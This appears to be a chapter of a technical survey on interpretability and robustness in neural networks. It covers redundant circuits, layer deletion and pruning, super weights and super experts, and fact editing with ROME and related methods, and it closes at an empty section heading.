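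In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted sufficient circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

A single circuit also allowed many interpretations. For example, XOR can mean "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A", and these use different intermediate steps. On average, about 536 ways of assigning logic gates to a circuit's neurons were consistent with the neurons' activations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers did not count the densest circuits. Training one network on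 several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates.

Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, a statistical term for whether the data can single out one answer. Their result shows that sufficiency alone cannot identify a unique circuit for a behaviour. They did not remove one perfect circuit from the intact network to see whether another would take over, so the result does not show that the network has 84 spares. Some of the 85 may differ only by connections that do nothing, like B and C in the first toy network.

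Makou and colleagues removed circuits they had found in Pythia-1.4B. Two circuits extracted from the same frequency band shared on average only 38% of their combined connections, yet each performed about as well on the data used to find the other. But when they replaced the activations on one circuit's connections and left the rest of the model intact, copying accuracy fell to 0% in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. If a complete circuit with no connections in common could have taken over, the model should have kept copying. This is evidence against such a circuit, although the replacement activations came from a prompt without the repeated words and may have interfered with it.

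Smaller parts of the copying circuit may still be interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. This suggests that several steps can use more than one route, and that the discovery method keeps different routes on different runs. Makou and colleagues therefore describe the 75 circuits as samples from a set of equivalent ones.

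To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an earlier word or answer from a memorised table. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. These models had two computations, but neither was a backup for the other, because the rules gave different answers.

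Yavuz's experiment with two-step questions seems to offer better evidence of interchangeable parts. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from running the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did. The smallest subset of the 12 that reversed the preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it.

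Replacing any one of these subsets breaks the correct answer, but this doesn't show that each subset can produce the answer on its own. Suppose the margin is 3 and each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 1 when replaced. Replacing any four neurons then reverses the preference, so the group contains three non-overlapping subsets that are each enough to reverse it, even though no neuron backs up any other. If the margin is 7, reversing the preference takes eight neurons, and any two subsets of eight must overlap.

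Yavuz's results resemble this example. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. However, Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data. Replacing several neurons together also had an effect about a fifth smaller than the sum of their separate effects, whereas backups would have made it larger than the sum.

### Joint effects in Geneformer

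Geneticists also compare a joint effect with the sum of separate effects when they study pairs of genes. The same comparison is central to *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells, with genes in place of words. Kendiukhov divided the model's residual stream into features using a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. The features are directions that the autoencoder learns so that it can describe each residual stream vector with only a few of them. Many of these features match known biological processes, such as cell division.

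Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three features, seven of them from a single process and one that combined DNA repair with cell division. He removed the features singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, then measured the change in features near the end of the model. The measure, Cohen's d, is the shift in a feature's average activation divided by its standard deviation. The ratio for three features is

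ratio = |d for A, B and C together| / (|d for A| + |d for B| + |d for C|)

The ratio averaged 0.59 for the seven single-process sets. An earlier study by Kendiukhov found a median of 0.74 for pairs. He reports a ratio of 1.0 for one feature and interprets the decline from 1.0 to 0.74 to 0.59 as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed.

The 1.0 is not a measurement, since with one feature the formula divides a number by itself. The other two values point away from backup, as the toy arrangements show:

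| How the components combine | Ratio for two | Ratio for three |
|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | Infinite | Infinite |
| Their effects add | 1 | 1 |
| All are needed | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If any one component suffices, removing one alone has no effect, so the ratio's denominator is zero while its numerator is not. Partial backups also push the ratio above 1. Kendiukhov found a ratio clearly above 1 in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. He suggests that each feature independently holds enough information about its process for later layers to use. But if so, removing a single feature should have had little effect, and the ratio should have been high.

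Features that share one pathway could produce the reported values without any backup. Suppose removing any one of three features has an effect of 1, of which 0.6 comes from breaking a chain that all three belong to and 0.4 from breaking a route of its own. Removing two has an effect of 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.4, for a ratio of 0.70. Removing all three has an effect of 1.8, for a ratio of 0.60. The interaction score defined earlier is positive for each pair, as it is for components that depend on each other.

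Each set contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features could plausibly have acted through the later ones in a shared chain. Removing a third feature after the other two usually had little additional effect, which also fits a chain. Backups show the opposite pattern, in which removing a component has a larger effect once the components it backs up are gone. Conditional Co-Ablation is designed to detect this pattern.

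The ratio can also fall below 1 for reasons unrelated to how the features are connected. If removing A raises a later feature and removing B lowers it, the two effects partly cancel when both are removed, but the formula adds their sizes. Removing more features also cannot lower a later feature that has already switched off. Such effects might explain why the set that combined DNA repair with cell division had a ratio of 0.56, about as low as the single-process sets, although one mixed set is not enough to be sure. Repeating the experiment with three features from the same layer would at least rule out a chain, because features in one layer cannot act through each other.

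## Deleting whole layers and single weights

Researchers can often delete a whole layer, containing hundreds of millions of weights, from the middle of a large language model and do only modest damage. Yet in several models, setting one particular weight to zero stops the model from producing readable text. Both findings hold because most parts of a model matter little on their own, while a few matter enormously and a random deletion almost never hits them.

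### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) altered every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models in turn, counting an attention layer and its MLP layer as one layer. In one experiment, they deleted a layer by zeroing everything it adds to the residual stream. In another, they swapped two adjacent layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the intact models' top predictions.

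That range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model, leaving predictions spread thinly over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Among the layers in between, swapping two did less harm than deleting one. When layers 10 and 11 are swapped, both still add something to the residual stream, even if each works from a slightly unfamiliar input, whereas deleting one removes its contribution altogether.

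Lad and colleagues explain the pattern with four stages. Early layers join pieces of words and names, the next layers build up features such as word meaning, later layers turn these into candidate predictions, and the last few suppress the wrong candidates. The evidence is mostly correlational. For example, a simple classifier identifies a word's sense best from the middle layers, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common only in the second half. The researchers suspect that the later-middle layers tolerate deletion because many neurons there promote the same prediction, and later layers may also compensate for the deletion, as they did in Chinchilla 7B. They caution that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

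### Why later layers can still use the stream

A layer adds its output to its input, so

input to layer 11 = input to layer 10 + output of layer 10

If layer 10 is missing, layer 11 receives what layer 10 would have received. This is close to its usual input as long as layer 10 normally adds little. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measure the difference as an angle:

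distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

The distance is 0 for two vectors in the same direction and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. Suppose the stream has length 10 when it reaches a middle layer, and the layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The stream's direction turns by about 6 degrees, a distance of 0.03. If the first layer receives a stream of length 1 and adds a vector of length 5 at right angles, the direction turns by 79 degrees, a distance of 0.44. Without the first layer, every later layer would receive a kind of input it never received in training.

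A layer with a small angle may still be needed, because a later layer may depend on the little that it adds. The disturbance from deleting a layer can also grow. Layer 11 computes a slightly different output from its altered input, which alters the input to layer 12, and so on. Deleting an earlier layer leaves more layers in which the disturbance can grow.

Older work on image networks supports the importance of the running sum. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues, in which networks that add each layer's output to its input survived the deletion of layers, while networks without this shortcut did not. Without the shortcut, each layer's output replaces its input, so deleting a layer gives the next one a quite different input. The 2023 paper repeated the experiment in a transformer and found that only the first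 layer was crucial, since deleting any other barely changed the quality of predictions.

### Pruning blocks of layers

Pruning makes a model smaller by permanently removing parts of it. Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. For each number of layers to remove, they found the run of consecutive layers whose input and output were closest in angle, removed it, and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount compared with pretraining.

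MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-2-70B normally scores about 69%. When layers were deleted, it stayed near that score until it had lost 40% to 50% of them, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at 45% to 55% of layers across the Llama-2 family, about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

The easiest blocks to remove were usually deep in the model but excluded the final layer, which changes the residual stream a lot. Removing the deepest layers before the final one, without measuring angles, worked badly at first, but after healing it worked nearly as well as choosing the block by angle. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not teach the model new knowledge. This is plausible, given how little text they used for healing.

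In the unhealed models, exam scores and next-token prediction collapsed at about the same point. After healing, the prediction loss rose slowly and steadily, even through the range where MMLU scores fell to chance. A pruned and healed model can predict ordinary text fairly well after losing most of its ability to answer exam questions.

More recent work suggests that the choice of layers matters little for light pruning. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), removing a random quarter of the layers was competitive after healing. Choosing layers by their measured effect on accuracy gave a normalised score of 60.5%, against 59.6% for choosing them by cosine similarity. With half the layers removed, the scores were 42.2% for the accuracy-based method, 31.2% for cosine similarity and 20.5% for random removal. The researchers used the test set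 to decide when to stop training, which may inflate all of these scores, but the gap at 50% is large.

Removing many layers also brings back the problem of joint effects, because a method that ranks layers one at a time may remove two that compensate for each other. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) estimates each layer's contribution while allowing for its dependence on the others. Its method matched or beat other layer-pruning methods at each level of pruning. The other methods' performance fell most on tests that require reasoning.

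### Knowledge questions and multi-step reasoning

Gromov and colleagues had already found that a model's tolerance to losing layers depended on the test. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell as soon as they removed any layers. So did scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. MMLU scores were still flat at that point.

Newer studies find the same split between reasoning and knowledge, but more pronounced. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) tested models that improve their answers by writing out more reasoning first. Removing just one or two layers could largely eliminate that improvement. Scores on long reasoning problems collapsed, while scores on knowledge tests remained stable.

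Small errors could accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If pruning lowers the chance of getting a single step right from 99.9% to 99%, accuracy on one-step questions barely changes, but the chance of completing 100 steps without an error falls from 90% to 37%.

Gromov and colleagues tested whether generating more text was the problem by having the pruned model write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering. Scores stayed flat over the same range as before, so the researchers favoured the view that deep layers perform the computations needed for reasoning. But this was a weak test of accumulating errors, because the written steps evidently did not help the model much. Writing them had lowered even the intact model's score from about 69% to 43%. HellaSwag is better evidence for the researchers' view, since it requires no written steps and scores on it still fell immediately.

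*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also suggests that pruning removes specific abilities. After several kinds of moderate retraining, pruned models recovered their performance more readily on classification than on reasoning tasks that require generated answers. They still had trouble with arithmetic and keeping track of parentheses, so pruning had damaged more than their fluency. The paper leaves open whether much larger retraining runs would restore these abilities.

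Anyone who claims that a model can lose a third of its layers "without loss" needs to name the test. Most of the early results came from multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to score the right option higher than a few others.

### One weight in Llama-7B

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one particular weight from Llama-7B stops the model from writing sensibly. This "super weight" is in the third layer's down projection, the matrix that carries the output of an MLP layer's neurons back to the residual stream. It connects neuron 7003 to entry 3968 of the stream.

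They found it with a single prompt. In each layer, they recorded the largest value entering the down projection and the largest value leaving it. Most layers had no unusual values, but the third had a spike in both. Each output is a sum of products:

output entry j = sum over neurons k of (activation of neuron k × weight from k to j)

When one activation and its weight are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly the whole output. The input spike's position therefore gives k and the output spike's position gives j, which together identify the weight. The researchers then zeroed that weight and repeated the search until no large spikes remained. Most models they examined had one to three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had six.

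For comparison, they zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights in Llama-7B, some of which were larger than the super weight. They measured average accuracy on seven tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

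| Llama-7B | Average accuracy (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11 | 73.51 | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22 | 69.88 | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14 | 0.52 | 1,211 |
| Super weight zeroed, activation restored | 50.09 | 12.79 | 721 |

Removing the super weight shifts the model's probability towards very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

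### Massive activations

The product of the neuron's activation and the super weight adds one enormous value to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues had earlier described such values as massive activations. They appear at the same position and with the same size whatever the prompt. They persist through most of the model because later layers add to the stream instead of replacing it. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B reduced this value by 75%.

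One huge entry in a stream vector can shrink the other entries that later layers receive at that position. Suppose the vector has 4,096 entries, one of 1,000 and the rest of about 1. The normalisation step before a layer divides by the root mean square, which is about 16 here and would be about 1 without the large entry. The other entries shrink to a sixteenth of their usual size, so the later layer receives nearly the same input whatever the token. Sun and colleagues likewise interpreted massive activations as constant bias terms.

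To see how much of the damage came from losing this activation, Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight but restored the activation where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because two of the seven restored scores, for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, restoring the activation recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy. It reversed only about 10% of the increase in log perplexity on WikiText-2.

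Much of the super weight's effect must therefore occur in some other way. The weight also contributes to entry 3968 at every other token, and the restoration did not bring those contributions back.

### Super weights in newer models

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in five models using the earlier team's coordinates. Zeroing one to six weights per model raised perplexity from below 14 to at least 3,500. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a four-option science test, from 80.3% to 25.6%. OLMo-7B still scored 60.5%, down from 73.3%, even though its perplexity rose to 42,024. A model that has almost completely lost the ability to predict text can still answer a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than the other three.

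In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the two largest weights had almost no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not every model has super weights. But they chose the weights by size alone, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that a weight can be larger than the super weight and hardly matter. Looking for activation spikes in the same five models would be a fairer test.

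The researchers also trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and froze the rest. ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%. Training 4,096 random weights in down projections instead raised it from 61% to 64%. The researchers call all the large weights they trained super weights, although zeroing had shown only two to be critical. The experiment suggests that large weights are sensitive to adjustment as well as deletion, but the comparison with random weights comes from a single training run.

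### Super experts

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that nearly all of a model's thousands of experts are individually expendable. They call the few exceptions super experts.

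The researchers looked for experts with extreme outputs in the layers where massive activations form. Qwen3-30B-A3B has one in each of three successive early layers, and together they build up the massive activation. The researchers then made the models skip these experts whenever the router selected them, and compared the results with those from skipping the same number of randomly chosen experts.

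| Model | Experts skipped | Test | Intact (%) | Super experts skipped (%) | Random experts skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 3 of 6,144 | ARC-Easy | 79.5 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 3 of 6,144 | GSM8K | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, long reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | Math-500 | 88.0 | 1.4 | 89.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | GSM8K | 57.3 | 24.3 | 58.2 |
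| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | Math-500 | 97.6 | 4.0 | 98.0 |

The damage again depends heavily on the test. Qwen3 lost about 3 points on easy science questions and nearly all of its score on long mathematical problems. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but the model solved none of the competition mathematics problems. On Math-500, the damaged models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can no longer reason, but a model that cannot finish an answer scores zero even if it can still reason.

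The researchers trace the damage to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention without carrying much meaning. The sink is usually the first token. In Qwen3, the router strongly favours the super experts for that token, their output gives it a massive activation, and later heads then attend to it. Removing the super experts cut attention to the first token by around 90% in most layers.

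Attention weights add up to 1, so any attention the first token loses moves to other tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token and 0.10 to the rest of the text. If the first token's share falls by 90%, it drops to 0.09 and the rest of the text gets 0.91. The head then copies about nine times as much from tokens that had received little attention. This can happen in many heads and at every later position, which would explain why removing so few experts can disrupt the whole model.

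*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) examines why a token's activation becomes so large. It approximates the modules involved with a matrix and finds that the trigger is the input direction this matrix amplifies most. The activation disappears suddenly when a layer with negative eigenvalues adds an opposing vector that cancels it.

### Average and worst-case robustness

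Average-case robustness is how well a model performs after a typical disturbance of a given size, and worst-case robustness is how well it performs after the most harmful disturbance of that size. The two can differ greatly. Removing Llama-7B's super weight raises its loss by about 5.4 nats per token. If removing any other single weight had no effect, the average increase across all of its roughly 7 billion weights would be less than a billionth of a nat per token.

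Random tests therefore provide almost no information about the worst case. Three experts drawn at random from Qwen3's 6,144 have about a 0.15% chance of including a super expert, so Su and colleagues would almost certainly have found random deletions harmless even if they had repeated the comparison many times.

Layers are few enough to test one by one, and such tests show that losing the first layer does the most damage, which is catastrophic. Robustness to losing a layer therefore depends on which layer it is, and the blocks that Gromov and colleagues pruned were mostly deep. Both they and Yu and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, where the super weight is in the second layer, far from the layers usually pruned. Deleting the second layer would remove the super weight too, and would probably do comparable damage.

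The disturbances that models meet in practice are often far from random. For example, engineers save memory by storing weights and activations with fewer bits, and some methods for doing this clip unusually large values, which can alter a super weight every time. Yu and colleagues found that keeping the super weights and massive activations at high precision made a very simple rounding method competitive with more elaborate ones. This precaution adds almost no overhead, but it requires knowing where these values are.

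Massive activations have the same size on every prompt, so resample ablation would miss them, much as it missed Yavuz's always-on neurons in Qwen3-0.6B.

No search so far has established the most damage that deleting a few weights can do. Finding a super weight sets a lower bound, but deleting some pair of weights could do just as much damage even if deleting either one alone is harmless. A model with 7 billion weights has more than 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many to test, and a search for activation spikes would miss any pair that was critical for another reason.

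## Editing stored facts

Fact editing aims to change a model's weights so that one answer changes and the rest stay the same, whereas zeroing a super weight damages nearly everything the model writes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In the paper's main example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" before the edit and "Paris" after it.

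Edits to a stored fact nearly always work on the prompt used to make them. Later studies have mostly examined how much of the old fact survives and what else the edit changes.

### Causal tracing

To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the model on the same prompt three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers store every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors that represent "Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one stored activation, at one position and layer, and let everything after it recompute. The restored activation's indirect effect is

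indirect effect = P("Seattle") with noise and restoration − P("Seattle") with noise alone

If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.30.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes the answer there.

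In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored an early activation but held the MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so those layers must act through the MLPs above them. They concluded that the middle MLP layers add facts about the Space Needle to the stream once the model has read its full name. Later attention heads copy what is needed to the end of the prompt.

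### Writing a new value for one key

ROME edits the down projection of one MLP layer, a matrix W that Meng and colleagues treat as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations, which identifies the subject, and the value v = Wk is what the layer recalls about it. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention heads.)

To edit the fact, the method first computes a key, k\*, for "Space Needle" by placing each of 50 short random texts before the name and averaging the activations at the name's last token. Then, with the model's weights still unchanged, it uses gradient descent to find a new value, v\*, that makes the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs it. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

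The last step changes W so that k\* produces exactly v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together. The matrix that an edit adds has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify which layer was edited.

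Suppose the layer has only two neurons, and we follow one entry of its output, which favours "Paris" over "Seattle". The neurons' weights to this entry are 1 and −1. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so the entry is currently 0, and v\* requires it to be 5. The first neuron is active for many subjects and the second for few, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and, for simplicity, zeros elsewhere. Then:

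- C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- Λ = 5 / 1.25 = 4
- change in weights = 4 × (0.25, 1) = (1, 4)

The new weights are 2 and 3, and the Space Needle's key now gives 5. Other subjects change too. For a subject with the key (1, 0), the entry goes from 1 to 2, and for one with the key (0, 1), it goes from −1 to 3. In general, the value for any other key k moves by this fraction of the intended change:

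leakage = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The leakage is 20% for the first subject and 80% for the second. ROME puts most of the change on the rarely active neuron, which spares the many subjects that rely on the other one.

The key depends almost entirely on the subject, so paraphrases that name the Space Needle produce nearly the same key and receive the new value. A prompt that begins "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" produces a different key, so changing the association from Seattle to the Space Needle takes a second edit.

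*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends ROME to edit many facts at once. MEMIT spreads the changes over several layers and fits all the new values as closely as possible instead of exactly.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on their Counterfact dataset, which pairs each fact with a false replacement. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, the right answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning a single layer also succeeded on every edited prompt, but only 40.4% of the similar subjects kept the right answer. These scores are lenient because one answer only has to be more probable than the other, and the model might write neither.

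### Where tracing points and where editing works

In ROME's tests, edits generalised best in roughly the layers where tracing effects peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the model stores facts there, but they had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success as

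rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

The rewrite score is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase, so an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between a fact's rewrite score and how strongly tracing placed the fact in that layer was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

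ROME's results varied little between layers, averaging 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so a fact's location could hardly have made a difference. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It was most informative when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task nearly identical to the tracing experiment.

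The researchers offer two explanations. One is that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this puzzling because layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones. It is less puzzling given Lad and colleagues' later finding that swapping two adjacent middle layers usually did little harm. The other explanation is that tracing finds the activations that carry a fact in the intact model, while editing finds weights that can change the output.

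The tracing result seems to extend beyond GPT models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Recall again depended on early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Edits worked for one-token answers but failed more often as answers grew longer. Performance largely recovered when the researchers also used partly filled-in answers to compute the new value, v\*, so the problem was how v\* was calculated, not which layer was edited.

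### How the old answer can return

If an edit only overrides the old answer, the circuit that produced that answer may still be there. When ROME edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, it changes what one layer outputs for the Space Needle, but other layers can still raise the logit of "Seattle". Suppose they raise it by 6 and the edited layer raises the logit of "Paris" by 9, so the model answers "Paris". If a differently worded prompt produces a key that matches only half as well, the edited layer adds only 4.5 to "Paris", and the model answers "Seattle" again without any further training.

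Paraphrases in the same format are therefore an easy test. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts in question form and then asked the model to complete a statement. About 70% of the edits that had worked on the question failed on the statement. For example, the edited GPT-2 XL answered 1904 when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. The researchers do not report whether the model also gave 1869 before the edit, so the example shows only that the new answer did not carry over to the statement.

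*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facts implied by an edit change with it. In one example from the paper's RippleEdits benchmark, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince should also become Carminowe's sibling, and answers about the professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's, but Prince's mother should stay the same.

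The researchers counted only edits that had succeeded, and only test questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. They compared ROME and MEMIT with MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes. The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 XL:

| Test | Example | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | MEND (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's sibling | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
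| Facts about the new answer | Professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Questions that lead to the subject | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

Accuracy was much higher, at least 86.8%, when the question used another name for the subject. Average scores across all the tests ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model, method and type of fact.

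The last row shows damage to facts the edit should not have changed. After a ROME edit, the model wrongly answered more than 60% of the questions about the same subject that it had previously answered correctly. This fits how ROME works. The key for "Prince" is much the same whether the prompt asks about his siblings or his mother, so the edited layer produces the new value in both cases. ROME's penalty protects only the continuation of "Prince is a".

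Cohen and colleagues also classified 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 20.5% of the failures repeated the old answer, 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong in some other way. The 20.5% figure understates how often old answers survive, because repeating the old answer is correct when a fact should not have changed. Even so, a surviving old circuit cannot account for most of the failures. Many edits disturb what the model knew without replacing it with a consistent set of facts.

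The researchers also tried a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. It beat ROME by 29 percentage points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The models could evidently draw many of these inferences when the fact was in the prompt, so the poor results of the weight edits were not due to an inability to reason. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still describes the performance of ROME, MEMIT and their successors on complex reasoning tasks as unsatisfactory, despite several attempts to improve it.

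### Editing the lookup stage

The choice of layer may still affect how well an edit holds, even if it hardly affects whether the edit works at first. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) divides factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later heads and MLP layers pick out the requested fact and turn it into an answer. An edit to the extraction stage could change the answer but leave the old fact in the residual stream, where a different kind of prompt might retrieve it.

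The researchers tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the athlete's sport from the stream after each layer. They chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the whole model and a similar number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing.

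When the researchers asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully. Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about facts from the Counterfact dataset, for which the researchers located the lookup layers with path patching instead of probes. But when they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most choices of which components to edit worked about equally well.

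The researchers then applied the probes to the edited athletes. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes could still identify the original sport in early layers almost 100% of the time. After lookup edits, the probes identified it least often, and in later layers they increasingly identified the new sport. This is the most direct evidence that an old fact can remain inside a model that gives the new answer. The evidence is somewhat circular, since the researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers. But the lookup edits also held up better when the researchers retrained the models on some of the original facts, a test that doesn't rely on probes.

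Guo and colleagues say their results qualify Hase and colleagues' conclusion that locating a fact does not help to edit it. The two studies are compatible, because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the original prompt, while Guo and colleagues tested whether the edit survived a change of format. The results don't clearly show how good ROME is, though. ROME already edits middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, which on this account should be close to the lookup stage. The components that Guo and colleagues selected by causal tracing included more of the extraction stage, and they edited these components by fine-tuning instead of a rank-one update.

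### Many edits in succession

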